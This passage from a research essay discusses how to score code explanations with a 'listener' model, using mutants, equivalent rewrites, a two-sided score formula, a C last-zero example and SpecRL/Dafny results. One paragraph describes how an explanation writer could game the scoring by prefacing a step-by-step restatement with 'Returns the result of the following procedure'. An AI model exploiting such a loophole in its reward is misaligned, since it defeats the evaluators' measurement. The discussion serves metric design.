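That final specification is a relational explanation in formal language, since it mentions neither the loop nor the point at which the method stops. But this is only one example, and Dafny's postconditions discourage restatement because they describe inputs and results, not the steps between them. A writer could still define a recursive function that copies the loop, and SpecRL has no rule against this. SpecRL can only score specifications that Dafny can run, whereas CLEVER banned specifications that Lean can run.

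When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wasn't rewarded for verification, it rejected more wrong results, but the share of its specifications that Dafny could verify fell below the supervised model's 1.72%. When it wasn't rewarded for rejecting wrong results, the share it rejected fell from 22.24% to 19.11%.

An examiner could use the same method for prose. The listener would read the explanation, see an array and a claimed result, and decide whether the result fits the explanation. The examiner would have to include some correct results, and the explanation would lose its reward if the listener rejected them, just as it does when the listener rejects the original program.

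Testing the listener with results instead of code also removes one of the restatement's advantages, because the listener can't match its phrases to the code. As in any output-prediction test, the relational explanation should do better if the arrays are long and the listener has little room to work through the steps.

But prose has no equivalent of Dafny's proof, which covers every permitted input. An explanation that gives correct results for a few arrays may still be wrong for others. Two listeners may also interpret the same English sentence differently, whereas a Dafny specification has a fixed meaning.

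### Accepting equivalent rewrites

Filtering removes the reward for irrelevant details but doesn't penalise them. The examiner can go further by asking the listener to accept programs that behave like the original. Let $M$ be the behaviour-changing mutants and $R$ a set of equivalent rewrites. A two-sided score averages the share of mutants rejected and the share of rewrites accepted:

$$D_2(E) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|\{m \in M : L(E, m) = 0\}|}{|M|} + \frac{|\{q \in R : L(E, q) = 1\}|}{|R|}\right), \qquad \text{provided that } L(E, p) = 1.$$

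Adding a true detail can now lower the score, because it may be true of the original but not of a rewrite. The best explanation should now fit every program that behaves like $p$ and no others, rather than as few programs as possible. The examiner can also put equivalent mutants in $R$ instead of discarding them.

This version of the last-zero function searches from the end:

```c
int f(const int *values, int length) {
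    for (int i = length - 1; i >= 0; i--) {
        if (values[i] == 0)
            return i;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

A literal listener rejects this program after reading the restatement, because `i` doesn't start at 0 and there is no `x`. A listener that follows the described steps and compares the results accepts it, because both procedures return the index of the last zero. With this program as the only rewrite, the scores are:

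| Explanation | Mutants rejected | Two-sided score, literal listener | Two-sided score, listener that compares results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 6/6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Relational | 6/6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 1/6 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| "This is a function" | 0/6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The relational explanation clearly scores higher with the literal listener, but the two explanations tie again with the listener that compares results. A length penalty can then separate them, as it can after filtering alone.

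Averaging the two shares gives "This is a function" half marks because it accepts everything. If the examiner multiplies the shares instead, "This is a function" gets 0 and the vague explanation gets 1/6. The restatement gets 0 from the literal listener, and the relational explanation still gets 1.

The result depends on the listener's instructions. Li and Shin asked whether code matched its description "functionally and syntactically", which leaves unclear how to judge a program that gives the right result by different steps. To penalise restatement, the examiner would have to give an instruction like: "If the explanation describes steps, reject any program that doesn't follow them, even if its results are the same. If it describes only results, judge only the results."

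This is difficult for the listener, which has to ignore equivalent behaviour when it reads a restatement but recognise it when it reads a relational explanation. A capable model may detect that the backwards search gives the same results and accept it despite the instructions, while a weaker one may reject it even after reading the relational explanation. The examiner would have to test the listener on programs with known answers before relying on it.

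A writer can also get around the instructions by beginning a restatement with "Returns the result of the following procedure". The writer is then claiming only that the results are the same, so the listener should accept the backwards search, and the restatement gets full marks. The examiner could tell the listener to treat any described procedure as a claim about the code's steps, but that would also penalize explanations that use a short procedure to clarify a difficult result.

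The literal instructions also penalise useful explanations. "Each later zero overwrites `x`" helps a developer who wants to change the original function, but the listener has to reject the backwards search because the statement isn't true of it. Given "Sorts the list with merge sort", the listener also has to reject a rewrite that uses another sorting algorithm, even if the reader chose merge sort for its worst-case speed. A score that accepts every program with the same results suits readers who want to call a function, but for readers who want to change it, the examiner would need to limit the rewrites to programs that share the mechanism those readers care about.

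Finding rewrites also takes work. Hamidi and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to write ten programs from each unaltered description, and an examiner could do the same and keep those that behave like the original. But wrongly accepting a program as a rewrite does more harm than wrongly discarding it as an equivalent mutant. Suppose the tests never include an array with two zeros, so a program that returns the first zero passes as a rewrite. If the examiner had discarded this program as a mutant, the word "last" in an explanation would not raise the score. When the program is kept as a rewrite, "last" lowers the score, because a listener who reads that word correctly rejects the program. The examiner therefore needs stronger evidence to accept a program as a rewrite than to drop it as a mutant.
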